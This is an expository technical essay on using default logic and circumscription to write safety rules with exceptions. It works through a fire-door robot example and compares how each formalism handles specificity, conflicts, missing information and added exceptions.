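# Default logic, circumscription, autoepistemic logic and answer set programming for writing safety rules with exceptions

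## What it takes to state a prohibition with exceptions

Nonmonotonic logics are formal languages for reasoning with rules that usually hold but have exceptions. In these logics, a conclusion may no longer follow once a new fact is added, which cannot happen in the ordinary logic of mathematics. As Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński recount in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2007), artificial intelligence researchers have studied such logics extensively since the early 1980s, partly because most everyday rules ("birds fly", "university professors teach") have exceptions.

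Default logic, circumscription, autoepistemic logic and answer set programming are four languages of this kind. Default logic adds inference rules that apply unless something known contradicts them. Circumscription assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Autoepistemic logic lets a reasoner draw conclusions from what it does not believe. Answer set programming builds a similar idea into a programming language.

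In AI safety, these languages can be used to write a safety specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a verifier that uses a model of the world to check a system against such a specification, and produces either a proof that the system meets it or a bound on the probability of failure. If the specification states a prohibition without exceptions where people meant to allow them, the verifier will certify the wrong behaviour, such as a robot keeping a fire door shut on people trying to escape.

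The best way to write such rules is unsettled. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists finding languages for context-dependent safety specifications as a research direction. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) looked through agent frameworks, policy languages and published model specifications and found no shared vocabulary or design principles for the people who write them.

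Engineers already write robot requirements with exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. At mealtime the robot must tell the user within ten minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later. If it finds the person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. The rules in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also consist of a default followed by ordered "unless" clauses. Each exception in the care robot's rules has a name, and the robot has some way to check whether it holds. Such rules are harder to write when nobody can name all the exceptions, or when the robot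 cannot check them.

### The fire door

One small example is enough to bring out most of the difficulties. A robot works in a building with fire doors, under three rules:

1. The robot must normally not open a fire door.
2. During an evacuation it normally may.
3. It must not open the door if there is smoke behind it.

The smoke rule is a strict rule, one that admits no exception. The other two are defaults: each applies unless something known blocks it. Write *door* for "the robot is at a closed fire door that it could open", *evacuation* and *smoke* for the two circumstances, and *forbidden* for "the robot must not open the door". *Allowed* is the negation of *forbidden*. Most people who read the three rules would want these verdicts:

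| What the robot knows | Wanted verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| door | forbidden | The general prohibition applies |
| door, evacuation | allowed | The evacuation permission overrides the prohibition |
| door, evacuation, smoke | forbidden | The smoke rule admits no exception |

The wording does not specify that the evacuation permission overrides the general prohibition. Readers infer this because "a fire door during an evacuation" is a special case of "a fire door". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this the Specificity Principle and illustrates it with penguins: birds usually fly, penguins are birds, and penguins usually do not fly, so a penguin presumably does not fly. A formal language must either build in this principle or leave the rule writer to state which rule takes precedence.

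### Why a plain conditional yields nothing

Take classical logic first, meaning ordinary propositional or first-order logic. The most direct translation of the two defaults is

door → forbidden
door ∧ evacuation → ¬forbidden

where ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not" and → is "if ... then". Add the facts *door* and *evacuation*, and both *forbidden* and its negation follow. Classical logic allows any conclusion whatever from a contradiction, so the rules become useless at the very moment when the alarm goes off.

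The obvious repair is to put the exception into the condition:

door ∧ ¬evacuation → forbidden

This version removes the contradiction, but *forbidden* no longer follows when the robot knows only *door*. A sentence follows classically only if it is true in every situation that fits the premises, and in one such situation an evacuation is under way and the robot is allowed to open the door. To derive *forbidden*, someone must add ¬evacuation as a fact, but a building's systems usually report only the alarms that have sounded. *On Reasoning by Default* (Reiter, 1978) shows the same problem with birds. "Birds fly" and "penguins are birds that do not fly" clash. Rewriting the first rule as "birds that are not penguins, not ostriches, ... fly" removes the clash, but then we cannot conclude that Tweety flies if we know only that she is a bird.

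Reading "unless" as a word of classical logic does not help. The philosopher W. V. Quine read "p unless q" as "p or q", with both possibly true, and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) notes that some formal versions of robot ethics rules have followed him. "Forbidden unless evacuation" then becomes "forbidden or evacuation". For a robot at the door, this is equivalent to the repaired conditional and leaves the same cases undecided. Adding exceptions in separate sentences causes another problem, because p ∨ q ∨ r is not equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), where ∨ is "or" and ∧ is "and". Suppose an author writes "forbidden unless evacuation" and later adds "forbidden unless maintenance". Together the two sentences mean "forbidden, or both evacuation and maintenance", so an evacuation alone no longer lifts the prohibition. The author has to go back and rewrite the first sentence.

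Rewording the rules will not solve this problem, because classical logic is monotonic: adding premises never removes a conclusion. If q follows from a set of sentences A, and B contains everything in A, then q also follows from B. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the reason. A proof from A uses only sentences of A, so it is also a proof from B, and every situation in which B is true is one in which A is true. In the table, if a set of classical rules yielded *forbidden* from *door* alone, it would also yield *forbidden* from *door* and *evacuation*, where the wanted verdict is the opposite. No set of classical sentences can therefore give all three verdicts from the facts in the left-hand column. Someone writing the rules in classical logic has to add more to that column, above all a statement that each listed exception is absent.

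An inference relation is nonmonotonic if adding premises can remove conclusions, as when *forbidden* no longer follows once we learn of an evacuation. Erik Sandewall had proposed an inference rule with an "unless" condition by 1972, and later languages made the idea precise in different ways.

### The list of exceptions has no end

An author cannot list every exception to a rule for the robot to check, a difficulty McCarthy named the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, one needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and matching in size. Each qualification makes the rule harder to apply, yet McCarthy observes that anyone can still think of another. He makes the same point with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. An uncooperative solver proposes a bridge, which the puzzle does not rule out,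 and then a helicopter. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak, and then that a sea monster may swallow it.

The rule against opening the fire door also has open-ended exceptions. Opening it may be right because a fire officer orders it, or because someone is injured on the other side. The permission to open it during an evacuation has open-ended exceptions too, since smoke, leaking gas or a collapsed staircase is each a reason to keep it shut.

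Replacing the list of exceptions with a single word, as in door ∧ ¬abnormal → forbidden, is not enough, as Brewka and colleagues show with their example about professors. Someone would still have to define "abnormal", which again means completing the list. Even with a perfect definition, the rule would not apply until someone proved that the present case is normal, and the information needed to prove this is usually missing. The rule's author wants it to apply when all anyone knows is that the robot is at a fire door.

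McCarthy's solution is to state that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and then to conjecture that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. He treated this conjecture as a rule of inference in puzzles, which by convention mention everything relevant, but as a hypothesis at a real river. The distinction matters for safety rules because a nonmonotonic logic does not supply exceptions that nobody wrote down. If the rules let a robot open a door in an evacuation and make an exception for smoke but not for gas, they will still permit a robot that has detected gas to open it.

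Assigning probabilities to unlikely exceptions, such as the bridge or the sea monster in McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle, does not solve the qualification problem, because someone has to think of an exception, such as the presence of gas, before estimating how likely it is. McCarthy argues that people settle on the normal reading before the odd possibilities occur to them, so they do not yet have a list of outcomes to attach probabilities to. Probabilities can still be useful for safety, for example in stating a smoke detector's error rate.

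### What silence means

The meaning of a prohibition with exceptions depends on how we treat unstated facts. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two policies. Under the open-world assumption, used in classical logic, an unstated fact is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, any basic statement that we cannot prove counts as false. An airline's database uses the closed-world assumption. If it has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, there is no such flight, since listing every pair of cities without a connection would be impractical.

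For the fire door, the closed-world assumption supplies what the repaired conditional lacked, provided it covers *evacuation* alone. If no evacuation can be proved, there is none, so opening the door is forbidden. Reiter's version covers every predicate, which leads to a contradiction here. In classical logic, door ∧ ¬evacuation → forbidden is equivalent to door → evacuation ∨ forbidden. From *door*, one can prove that either there is an evacuation or opening is forbidden, but neither by itself. Under the assumption both are therefore false, which contradicts the rule. Reiter found this trouble with "or" in general, and proved that it cannot arise in a consistent database whose clauses each contain at most one unnegated statement. The repaired conditional, written as a clause, contains two. To use it safely, one must check for "no evacuation" before concluding *forbidden*, rather than treat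 the rule as a symmetrical "or". Nonmonotonic rule languages can express that direction.

Reiter also warned that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline has that knowledge of its own flights, but a robot seldom has it of the far side of a door. The harm from a wrong guess depends on which fact is missing. If the robot has no report of an evacuation and assumes there is none, it leaves the door shut, which is the safer choice for containing a fire but not for anyone trapped. If it has no report of smoke because the detector is broken and assumes there is none, it opens the door onto a fire. The wanted verdict for *door* and *evacuation* carries this risk, since it is "allowed" on facts that do not mention smoke.

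### When the rules support two answers

Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the rule writer forgets to state that the evacuation permission takes precedence, and the language does not automatically prefer the more specific rule. During an evacuation, the rules then produce two coherent and complete sets of conclusions, called extensions. One contains *forbidden*, from the general prohibition, and the other contains *allowed*, from the permission.

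A skeptical conclusion holds in every such set, as *evacuation* does because it is a given fact in both. A credulous conclusion holds in at least one, as *forbidden* and *allowed* each do. The standard example is Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism, while a credulous one accepts either conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credulous reasoning suits practical decisions, where it identifies the options and the reasoner then chooses among them on other grounds. A robot at a fire door may have no other grounds for choosing. Opening the door on a credulous permission ignores an equally supported prohibition, but holding out for a skeptical permission may keep people waiting on the other side.

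### Five tests for a language

The comparison of the languages uses five tests. The basic test is whether an encoding of the three rules gives the three wanted verdicts from the facts in the table, without anybody having to add that there is no evacuation or no smoke. The test for missing information, with a broken smoke detector as the standard case, is whether the rule writer can make the language treat "no smoke reported" differently from "no smoke". The test for conflict is to remove the precedence between the prohibition and the evacuation permission, then see whether the language yields two sets of conclusions, one, or none, and whether the rule writer gets any warning.

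The fourth test is how easily a new exception can be added. Suppose the building's managers decide that a drill does not lift the prohibition, so that *door*, *evacuation* and *drill* together should give "forbidden". A good encoding lets the rule writer add one line instead of finding and editing the old rules. McCarthy calls this property elaboration tolerance. In his essay on it, reproduced on the website of SWI-Prolog (a logic programming system), he writes that adding new formulas is the simplest kind of elaboration and that tolerance of change requires nonmonotonic reasoning. The last test is whether there is software that computes the verdicts and whether anyone still maintains it.

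## Writing the rule in Reiter's default logic

Default logic uses classical logic for everything the rule writer is certain of and expresses each default as an inference rule. Reiter (1979; journal version 1980), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described the conclusions of such rules as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. Sandewall's "unless" rule of 1972 had much the same form. It let a reasoner infer C from A as long as the reasoner could not also infer B. According to Brewka and colleagues, Sandewall saw that such rules can support several sets of conclusions, and Reiter's advance was to specify which beliefs a reasoner must check before deciding that nothing blocks a conclusion.

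### Defaults and extensions

A default has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

It means: if the prerequisite is known, and the justification is consistent with what is known, draw the conclusion. A default may have several justifications, and each must then be consistent on its own. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, gives the example of German football organisers whose games take place unless there is snow in the stadium:

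football : ¬snow / takesPlace

The organisers only need to have no information that it will snow. The rule writer decides how to treat each missing fact by making it either a prerequisite, which must be proved, or a justification, which only has to not be disproved.

A default theory is a pair (D, W), where D is a set of defaults and W is a set of classical sentences, including the known facts and the strict rules. A default with variables, such as one about every door in a building, is shorthand for all its instances.

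"Consistent with what is known" has to mean consistent with all the beliefs the reasoner ends up with, including those that come from defaults. Antoniou gives the example of someone who belongs both to the Greens, who normally dislike cars, and to a motorists' association, whose members normally like them. If the reasoner checked both justifications against the original facts alone, both defaults would apply and produce a contradiction.

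The formal definition handles this circularity with a guess. Take any set of sentences S as the guess, and let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

1. contains W,
2. contains every classical consequence of its own members, and
3. contains the conclusion of each default whose prerequisite it contains and whose justifications are each consistent with S.

Given a candidate set S, each default either becomes an ordinary inference rule from its prerequisite to its conclusion or is discarded. Γ(S) is the set of everything that can be derived from W using the remaining rules. A set E is an extension of the theory if E = Γ(E), meaning that exactly E can be derived from W using the rules kept for E.

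The definition with Γ requires every conclusion to be derivable from the facts without assuming itself, a property called groundedness. Asking only for a smallest set that contains W and to which no further default applies would be too weak. Suppose the only default is "opening a fire door is normally forbidden" and the only fact is *door*. The set of everything that follows from *door* and ¬forbidden meets the weaker conditions. The default does not apply to it, because ¬forbidden contradicts the default's justification, and no smaller part of the set meets the conditions. Yet nothing supports the permission, and a robot that reasoned this way could permit itself anything by assuming that it had permission. The definition with Γ excludes this set because, with the set as the guess, the default drops out and *door* alone does not yield ¬forbidden.

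### Finding the extensions by hand

The definition does not provide a way to construct an extension, but a result of Reiter's limits the search. Every extension consists of the classical consequences of W together with the conclusions of the defaults that apply in it. With n defaults there are at most 2ⁿ candidates, and we can test each in three steps:

1. Guess which defaults apply.
2. Add their conclusions to W and take all the classical consequences. Call the result S.
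3. Drop every default with a justification that contradicts S, derive what the remaining ones yield from W, and compare the result with S.

Antoniou describes another method that avoids guessing the whole set in advance. The reasoner applies one default at a time and keeps two lists. The first contains everything now known, and the second contains everything that must not turn out true because an applied default assumed the opposite. If a sentence appears on both lists, the attempt fails and the reasoner tries another order. If no further default applies and the lists do not overlap, the first list is an extension. Antoniou proves that this method finds exactly the extensions given by the original definition.

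### The fire door with normal defaults

A default is normal if its justification is the same as its conclusion. The most direct encoding of the fire-door rules uses two normal defaults and one strict rule:

- Prohibition: door : forbidden / forbidden
- Permission: door ∧ evacuation : ¬forbidden / ¬forbidden
- Smoke rule, in W: door ∧ smoke → forbidden

If the robot knows only *door*, the permission's prerequisite is not established, so only the prohibition applies and the single extension contains *forbidden*. If the robot knows *door*, *evacuation* and *smoke*, the strict rule yields *forbidden* without any default, and this blocks the permission.

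The difficulty comes with *door* and *evacuation*, where there are four guesses to check:

| Defaults guessed to apply | Defaults that survive the check | Result derived from W | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | A contradiction | No |
| Prohibition | Prohibition | forbidden | Yes |
| Permission | Permission | ¬forbidden | Yes |
| Both | Neither, since the guess is contradictory | Only W and its consequences | No |

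The theory has two extensions, one for each verdict, so a skeptical reasoner concludes neither *forbidden* nor its negation. The evacuation permission is the more specific rule, but default logic does not rank defaults by specificity. Brewka and colleagues get the same outcome for a professor who chairs a department, given the defaults that professors teach and that chairs do not.

In return, a theory containing only normal defaults always has at least one extension, as Reiter proved. A normal default adds to the reasoner's beliefs exactly what it assumed, so no later default can apply and contradict that assumption. Normal theories are also semi-monotonic, so if we add another normal default, each old extension is contained in some extension of the new theory.

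Semi-monotonicity is an obstacle for a rule writer who wants to add exceptions. If the theory contains only the prohibition and the facts *door* and *evacuation*, it has one extension, which contains *forbidden*. Some extension will still contain *forbidden* whatever normal defaults the writer adds. In a purely normal theory, then, no new default can override an old one. The writer has to make the exception a strict rule, rank the defaults, or change the form of the old default.

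### Naming the exception in the justification

Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo took up the last of these options in 1981. Their example, which Antoniou retells, is Bill, a high school dropout. Dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, so two normal defaults lead to the conclusion that Bill has a job. They block this conclusion by letting the second default apply only if it is consistent to assume that the person is not a dropout. Such a default is called semi-normal, meaning that its justification implies its conclusion but may contain further conditions.

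For the fire door, only the prohibition changes:

- Prohibition: door : forbidden ∧ ¬evacuation / forbidden
- Permission: door ∧ evacuation : ¬forbidden / ¬forbidden
- Smoke rule, in W: door ∧ smoke → forbidden

When *door* is the only fact, nothing contradicts the assumption that there is no evacuation, so the prohibition applies. The extension contains *forbidden* but not ¬evacuation, so the robot has relied on there being no evacuation without believing it.

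With *door* and *evacuation*, the facts contradict the prohibition's justification, so the prohibition cannot apply in any consistent extension. Of the two remaining guesses, the guess that no default applies fails because the permission then applies and derives ¬forbidden, which was not in the guess. The guess that the permission applies succeeds because the check derives exactly what we guessed. The only extension therefore contains ¬forbidden. When we add *smoke*, the strict rule derives *forbidden* and blocks the permission.

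| What the robot knows | Normal defaults | Exception named in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| door | forbidden | forbidden |
| door, evacuation | two extensions, one for each verdict | allowed |
| door, evacuation, smoke | forbidden | forbidden |

The semi-normal encoding passes the basic test, but it has an unwanted side effect. W contains door ∧ smoke → forbidden as a classical sentence, so its contrapositive also holds, and door and ¬forbidden together imply ¬smoke. During an evacuation with no smoke report, the robot first concludes that it may open the door and then infers from this permission that the air behind the door is clear.

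This does harm as soon as another rule depends on the question. Suppose the robot should call an operator whenever it cannot tell whether there is smoke. Default logic can express this with two justifications that contradict each other, each of which only has to be consistent on its own:

evacuation : smoke, ¬smoke / callOperator

The default applies when neither *smoke* nor its negation follows. But here ¬smoke does follow, from the permission, so the robot never makes the call. The writer can prevent this by turning the smoke rule into a one-way inference rule, a default whose justification is trivially true:

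door ∧ smoke : true / forbidden

The three verdicts stay the same, but the robot no longer concludes that there is no smoke. During an evacuation without a smoke report, it has permission to open the door and also calls the operator.

### Adding the drill

A drill should not lift the prohibition. A new default that forbids opening the door during a drill would conflict with the evacuation permission and again produce two extensions. Adding ¬drill to the permission's justification avoids the conflict but requires editing an old rule. The simplest way to add just one line and leave the old rules unchanged is to make the drill rule strict, which rules out any later exception to it.

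A writer who expects more exceptions can prepare for them with abnormality predicates, which mark the cases in which a rule does not apply. Let ab1 mean that the prohibition does not apply and ab2 that the evacuation permission does not:

- door : forbidden ∧ ¬ab1 / forbidden
- door ∧ evacuation : ¬forbidden ∧ ¬ab2 / ¬forbidden
- evacuation : ab1 ∧ ¬ab2 / ab1

The third default switches the prohibition off during an evacuation, unless the permission is itself switched off. These defaults give the same three conclusions as before. Handling the drill now takes one new formula in W, drill → ab2. Given *door*, *evacuation* and *drill*, ab2 follows and blocks the second and third defaults. Nothing then yields ab1, so the prohibition applies and the single extension contains *forbidden*. The method makes later additions short, but the writer has to put the ab predicates into every rule before knowing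 which rules will need exceptions.

### Rules that leave no extension

Defaults that are not normal can leave a theory with no extension at all, and one rule is enough. Suppose a cautious writer wants to say "if nothing settles whether the robot may open the door, treat it as forbidden", and writes

door : ¬forbidden / forbidden

Let *door* be the only fact. If a guess does not contain *forbidden*, the default applies and adds it. If the guess does contain *forbidden*, the default does not apply and nothing else supports *forbidden*, so no guess matches the set derived from it. The writer should have used the normal default, door : forbidden / forbidden, which differs by one negation sign.

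Semi-normal defaults can fail in the same way, though it takes more of them. Suppose three fire doors form a ring and a ventilation engineer wants each one shut unless the next one is:

- true : shut1 ∧ ¬shut2 / shut1
- true : shut2 ∧ ¬shut3 / shut2
- true : shut3 ∧ ¬shut1 / shut3

If we guess that no door is shut, all three defaults apply. If we guess that only door 1 is shut, the default for door 2 also applies, because we haven't assumed that door 3 is shut. If we guess that doors 1 and 2 are shut, the justification of the default for door 1 fails, and nothing supports *shut1*. If we guess that all three are shut, no default applies. The remaining guesses differ only in the numbering of the doors, so there is no extension. Each rule is reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong. David Etherington found a sufficient condition for a semi-normal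 theory to have an extension, and a writer who keeps to it can rule out such failures.

This failure also affects unrelated rules. Antoniou starts with a theory that has one extension and whose only default is true : p / p, then adds true : q / ¬q. The new theory has no extension, so p is lost too, although the added default does not mention it. In a building's rule book, one self-defeating rule about lifts would leave the robot with no extension to use for decisions about fire doors.

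If a theory has no extensions, every sentence trivially holds in all of them, so a skeptical reasoner that applies the definition literally would report both that opening the door is forbidden and that it is allowed. It should check that an extension exists before answering any skeptical query.

Antoniou sets out two views on whether the logic is at fault here. One is that users are responsible for supplying meaningful rules, just as nobody blames a programming language for an error in a program. The other is that a logic should tolerate faults, because rules increasingly come from many sources, and some that make sense separately cause problems when combined. The second view fits a building whose fire officer, security firm and ventilation engineer each write rules for the same robot. Still, a missing extension at least shows that something is wrong, provided the software reports it.

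### Why storing a conclusion can change the verdict

A program that answers many queries will often save a result so that it does not have to derive it again. In classical logic this is always safe. For nonmonotonic logics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the corresponding property, cautious monotony, among the central principles: if a set of premises supports two conclusions, then adding one of them to the premises should not remove the other. Skeptical reasoning in default logic does not have this property. David Makinson's counterexample needs only two defaults, both normal:

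- true : a / a
- a ∨ b : ¬a / ¬a

With no facts, the first default yields *a*, and *a* ∨ *b* follows from it. This satisfies the second default's prerequisite, but *a* contradicts its justification, so the only extension is the one containing *a*. If we add *a* ∨ *b* as a fact, even though it already followed from the theory, the second default no longer needs the first to establish its prerequisite. A second extension then appears, containing ¬*a* and *b*, so *a* is no longer a skeptical conclusion.

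The same can happen at the fire door. Suppose a maintenance system flags a door if opening it is forbidden or its sensor is faulty, and a robot may normally open a flagged door to inspect it:

- W: door, and flagged ↔ (forbidden ∨ faulty)
- door : forbidden / forbidden
- flagged : ¬forbidden / ¬forbidden

At first there is one extension, in which opening the door is forbidden and the door is flagged for that reason. The program then saves *flagged* as a fact, without the reason for it. This creates a second extension, even though no one has changed a rule or reported anything new about the building. In the second extension, the robot may open the door and the sensor is faulty, since that is the only remaining explanation for the flag. A skeptical reasoner can no longer conclude that opening the door is forbidden, and a credulous one may open it.

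Torsten Schaub's solution, as Antoniou describes it, is to store a derived conclusion as a default instead of a fact. This "lemma default" has a prerequisite that is always true, and its justifications are all the assumptions that went into the derivation. For the flag it is

true : forbidden / flagged

In the unwanted extension, ¬forbidden contradicts the stored default's justification, so the default does not apply and the extension disappears. Adding a lemma default to a theory never changes its extensions.

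The guarantee holds only for a fixed set of facts, because a lemma default records the assumptions behind a conclusion but not the facts. When the robot moves away, *door* is no longer a fact, yet the stored default would still yield *flagged*. A program that uses lemma defaults must also record which facts each default came from, and delete the default when any of those facts no longer holds.

### What the variants guarantee

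Several researchers have changed the definition of an extension to remove these problems. In 1988 Łukaszewicz proposed justified default logic, in which the reasoner records the justification of every default it applies. A new default may apply only if its conclusion is consistent with each recorded justification, so a default can no longer undermine itself or one that has already applied. Every theory then has at least one extension, and adding defaults never destroys one. A theory keeps all its original extensions and may gain new ones.

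For the faulty rule door : ¬forbidden / forbidden, this means the reasoner skips the default and still draws conclusions from the other rules, but the prohibition is lost without warning. The ring of doors has three extensions, each with a different door shut.

The additional extensions can also undo a precedence that the writer has set up. This happens in the encoding with ab1 and ab2 when the facts are *door* and *evacuation*. In the original logic, a reasoner who applies the prohibition first must later apply the default that yields ab1. This contradicts the prohibition's justification, so the attempt fails and only the extension with the permission remains. In justified default logic, the reasoner may stop before applying that default, so there is also an extension with *forbidden*. The simpler encoding with ¬evacuation in the justification avoids this problem because a fact, rather than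 another default, blocks the prohibition.

Constrained default logic, which Schaub introduced in 1992, goes further and requires all the justifications and conclusions of the applied defaults to be consistent together. It too guarantees an extension, and it also prevents a reasoner from relying on assumptions that cannot all be true. If one of a robot's two arms is known to be broken, for example, the reasoner cannot assume that both work. However, the rule for calling an operator can never apply, because its two justifications contradict each other. Incompatible assumptions can also be useful in everyday cases. In Antoniou's example, a traveller packs a sweater in case the weather is bad and a swimsuit in case it is good, but constrained default logic allows only one of the two.

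Saving a conclusion as a plain fact is still unsafe in both variants. Delgrande and Schaub compare them with rational and cumulative default logic in *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic*. Of the four, only cumulative default logic passes Makinson's test. It attaches supporting assumptions to each sentence, so a saved a ∨ b still carries the assumption *a*. Antoniou doubts that this is worth the extra computation when lemma defaults serve the same purpose.

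| Logic | Always has an extension | Assumptions must be consistent together | Conclusions can be saved as plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter's original | No | No | No |
| Justified (Łukaszewicz) | Yes | No | No |
| Constrained (Schaub) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rational (Mikitiuk and Truszczyński) | No | Yes | No |
| Cumulative (Brewka) | Yes | Yes | Only with their assumptions attached |

Delgrande and Schaub show how to translate a theory written for any of the four variants into one for the original logic, so that the extensions correspond one to one. A rule writer can therefore use a single program, built for the original logic, for all four variants.

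### An early use for access rules

Computer security researchers took up default logic early, for rules about who may read or change a file. Like the fire-door rule, these combine general prohibitions with permissions for special cases, and they must handle requests that nobody foresaw. Woo and Lam (1993) argued that authorization needs a precise meaning, separate from low-level mechanisms such as protection bits and access lists. They proposed a language for writing a "policy base", a set of authorization requirements with a formally defined meaning. In *A Logical Language for Expressing Authorizations*, Jajodia, Samarati and Subrahmanian call Woo and Lam's work the first attempt at a general framework for authorizations and say that it used default logic.

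They also name three drawbacks. Default rules may leave a request neither authorized nor denied, the framework does not specify how to resolve conflicts, and the language of default logic is not even semi-decidable, so no program is guaranteed to eventually confirm every conclusion that follows.

The fire-door rules written with normal defaults show the first two problems. During an evacuation, a skeptical reasoner gets no verdict and has no way to choose between the extensions. The complaint about decidability is correct for default logic with full first-order logic, as Brewka and colleagues confirm, but Woo and Lam describe the meaning of their own language as computable. The complaint also does not affect the fire-door rules, which involve a handful of propositions and two or three defaults. Guessing and checking therefore always finishes, though the number of guesses can double with each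 new default.

Jajodia and colleagues designed a more restricted language that a program can evaluate in polynomial time and that always either grants or denies a request. It does this by requiring the administrator to write explicit rules for resolving conflicts and deciding requests. In default logic, the writer of the fire-door rules can fail to specify how conflicts are resolved, and may discover the omission only when the robot's rules produce two extensions during an evacuation.

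## Writing the rule in circumscription

In circumscription, a rule writer states every rule, including each default, as an ordinary classical sentence rather than a special inference rule. Each default includes an abnormality predicate, as in door ∧ ¬ab1 → forbidden, and the rule writer assumes that as little as possible is abnormal. The robot can then assume the present case is normal without proof, unless the facts prevent it.

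### Minimal models

A model of a set of sentences is a situation in which they are all true. In classical logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every model. In circumscription, it only has to be true in the minimal models, which are those with no more abnormality than necessary. One model has less abnormality than another if everything abnormal in it is also abnormal in the other, but not the other way round. A model with fewer abnormal things doesn't necessarily have less abnormality in this sense. If only door 1 is abnormal in one model, and only doors 2 and 3 are abnormal in another, neither has less abnormality than the other, and both may be minimal.

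The comparison also depends on a policy that sorts the predicates into three groups. Minimised predicates, usually the abnormality predicates, should apply to as few things as possible. Varied predicates may change in any way that helps shrink the minimised ones. Fixed predicates may not change, so we can compare two models only if they agree on all of them. McCarthy (1985; journal version 1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, likens this to a minimisation problem in calculus, with a quantity to minimise, variables to adjust and constant parameters.

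Let A(P, Z) be the conjunction of all the rules and facts, where P stands for the minimised predicates and Z for the varied ones. In the notation of Brewka and colleagues, its circumscription is

A(P, Z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p < P]

Here ∃ means "there is", and p < P means that everything with property p also has property P, but not the reverse. The first part repeats the rules and facts. The second part excludes any choice of p and z that satisfies the same rules and facts with less abnormality. The formula is second-order because it quantifies over predicates as well as objects. Its models are exactly the minimal models of A.

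McCarthy's original 1980 version minimised chosen predicates and held all the others fixed. Instead of one second-order formula, it used a schema, a template into which the reasoner substitutes any predicate it can express. This version cannot handle the prohibition as written above. In one model, the robot is at the door, ab1 is true and *forbidden* is false. Making ab1 false would require making *forbidden* true, but *forbidden* is fixed, so the model is minimal and the prohibition does not follow. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the same argument for birds that fly unless abnormal. McCarthy's 1980 example avoids the problem by leaving the main rule out of the minimisation. He first minimises what can prevent a robot from moving a block, using only the sentences about obstacles, and then applies the rule that a move succeeds unless something prevents it.

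The later version lets other predicates vary and introduces the predicate ab. Since everything is abnormal in some way, McCarthy applies ab to separate aspects of an object, so a bird that cannot fly may still have normal feathers. The predicates ab1 and ab2 separate the fire door's abnormalities in the same way.

### The fire door with ab1 and ab2

The three rules become three classical sentences:

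- Prohibition: door ∧ ¬ab1 → forbidden
- Permission: door ∧ evacuation ∧ ¬ab2 → ¬forbidden
- Smoke rule: door ∧ smoke → forbidden

Let the policy minimise ab1 and ab2, vary *forbidden*, *evacuation* and *smoke*, and hold *door* fixed. Suppose the robot knows *door* and *evacuation*, and leave smoke aside for the moment. There are four combinations to check:

| ab1 | ab2 | Verdict | Minimal model? |
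|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | contradiction | No model exists |
| true | false | allowed | Yes |
| false | true | forbidden | Yes |
| true | true | either | No, because each of the two rows above has less abnormality |

The two minimal models conflict, as the two extensions did in default logic with normal defaults. Under circumscription, only what holds in both models follows, so the reasoning is skeptical. This can still give a useful conclusion. In an example McCarthy takes from Reiter, a man normally lives in his wife's city and in his employer's city, but his wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. It follows that he lives in one of the two. At the fire door, the corresponding conclusion is "forbidden or allowed", which we already knew.

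One way to remove the unwanted model is to add a sentence that switches off the prohibition during an evacuation:

- Cancellation: door ∧ evacuation → ab1

McCarthy calls such a sentence a "cancellation of inheritance" axiom. It forces ab1 to be true, which leaves *allowed* as the only verdict in the minimal models, though the axiom itself permits nothing. If there is smoke, the smoke rule yields *forbidden* and makes ab2 true as well. If the robot knows only *door*, the smallest model has no evacuation and no abnormality, and it contains *forbidden*, so the encoding passes the basic test in all three cases.

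Each new exception needs its own cancellation axiom. Suppose the writer adds that a fire officer's order normally permits opening the door, door ∧ order ∧ ¬ab3 → ¬forbidden, but adds no axiom cancelling the prohibition. Given an order but no evacuation, either the prohibition or the new permission could be the abnormal one, so the rules don't settle whether opening the door is forbidden. McCarthy had the same problem when he stated that canaries normally fly and that things in general normally do not, but not that canaries are birds. Nothing cancelled the general rule, so whether the canary flies remained undecided.

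The drill is harder to add because it needs two new axioms. The first, drill → ab2, blocks the evacuation permission, but the cancellation axiom still blocks the prohibition, so neither rule applies. The second, door ∧ drill ∧ ¬ab3 → forbidden, restores the prohibition during drills. McCarthy likewise counts two axioms for each new kind of flightless bird.

### Ranking the abnormalities

Ideally, the prohibition would return automatically whenever the permission failed. Adding the natural formula, door ∧ evacuation ∧ ¬ab2 → ab1, does not achieve this, although it is meant to cancel the prohibition only while the permission is in force. Classically, it means only that at least one of ab1 and ab2 is true during an evacuation. This already follows from the two defaults, so the two minimal models remain.

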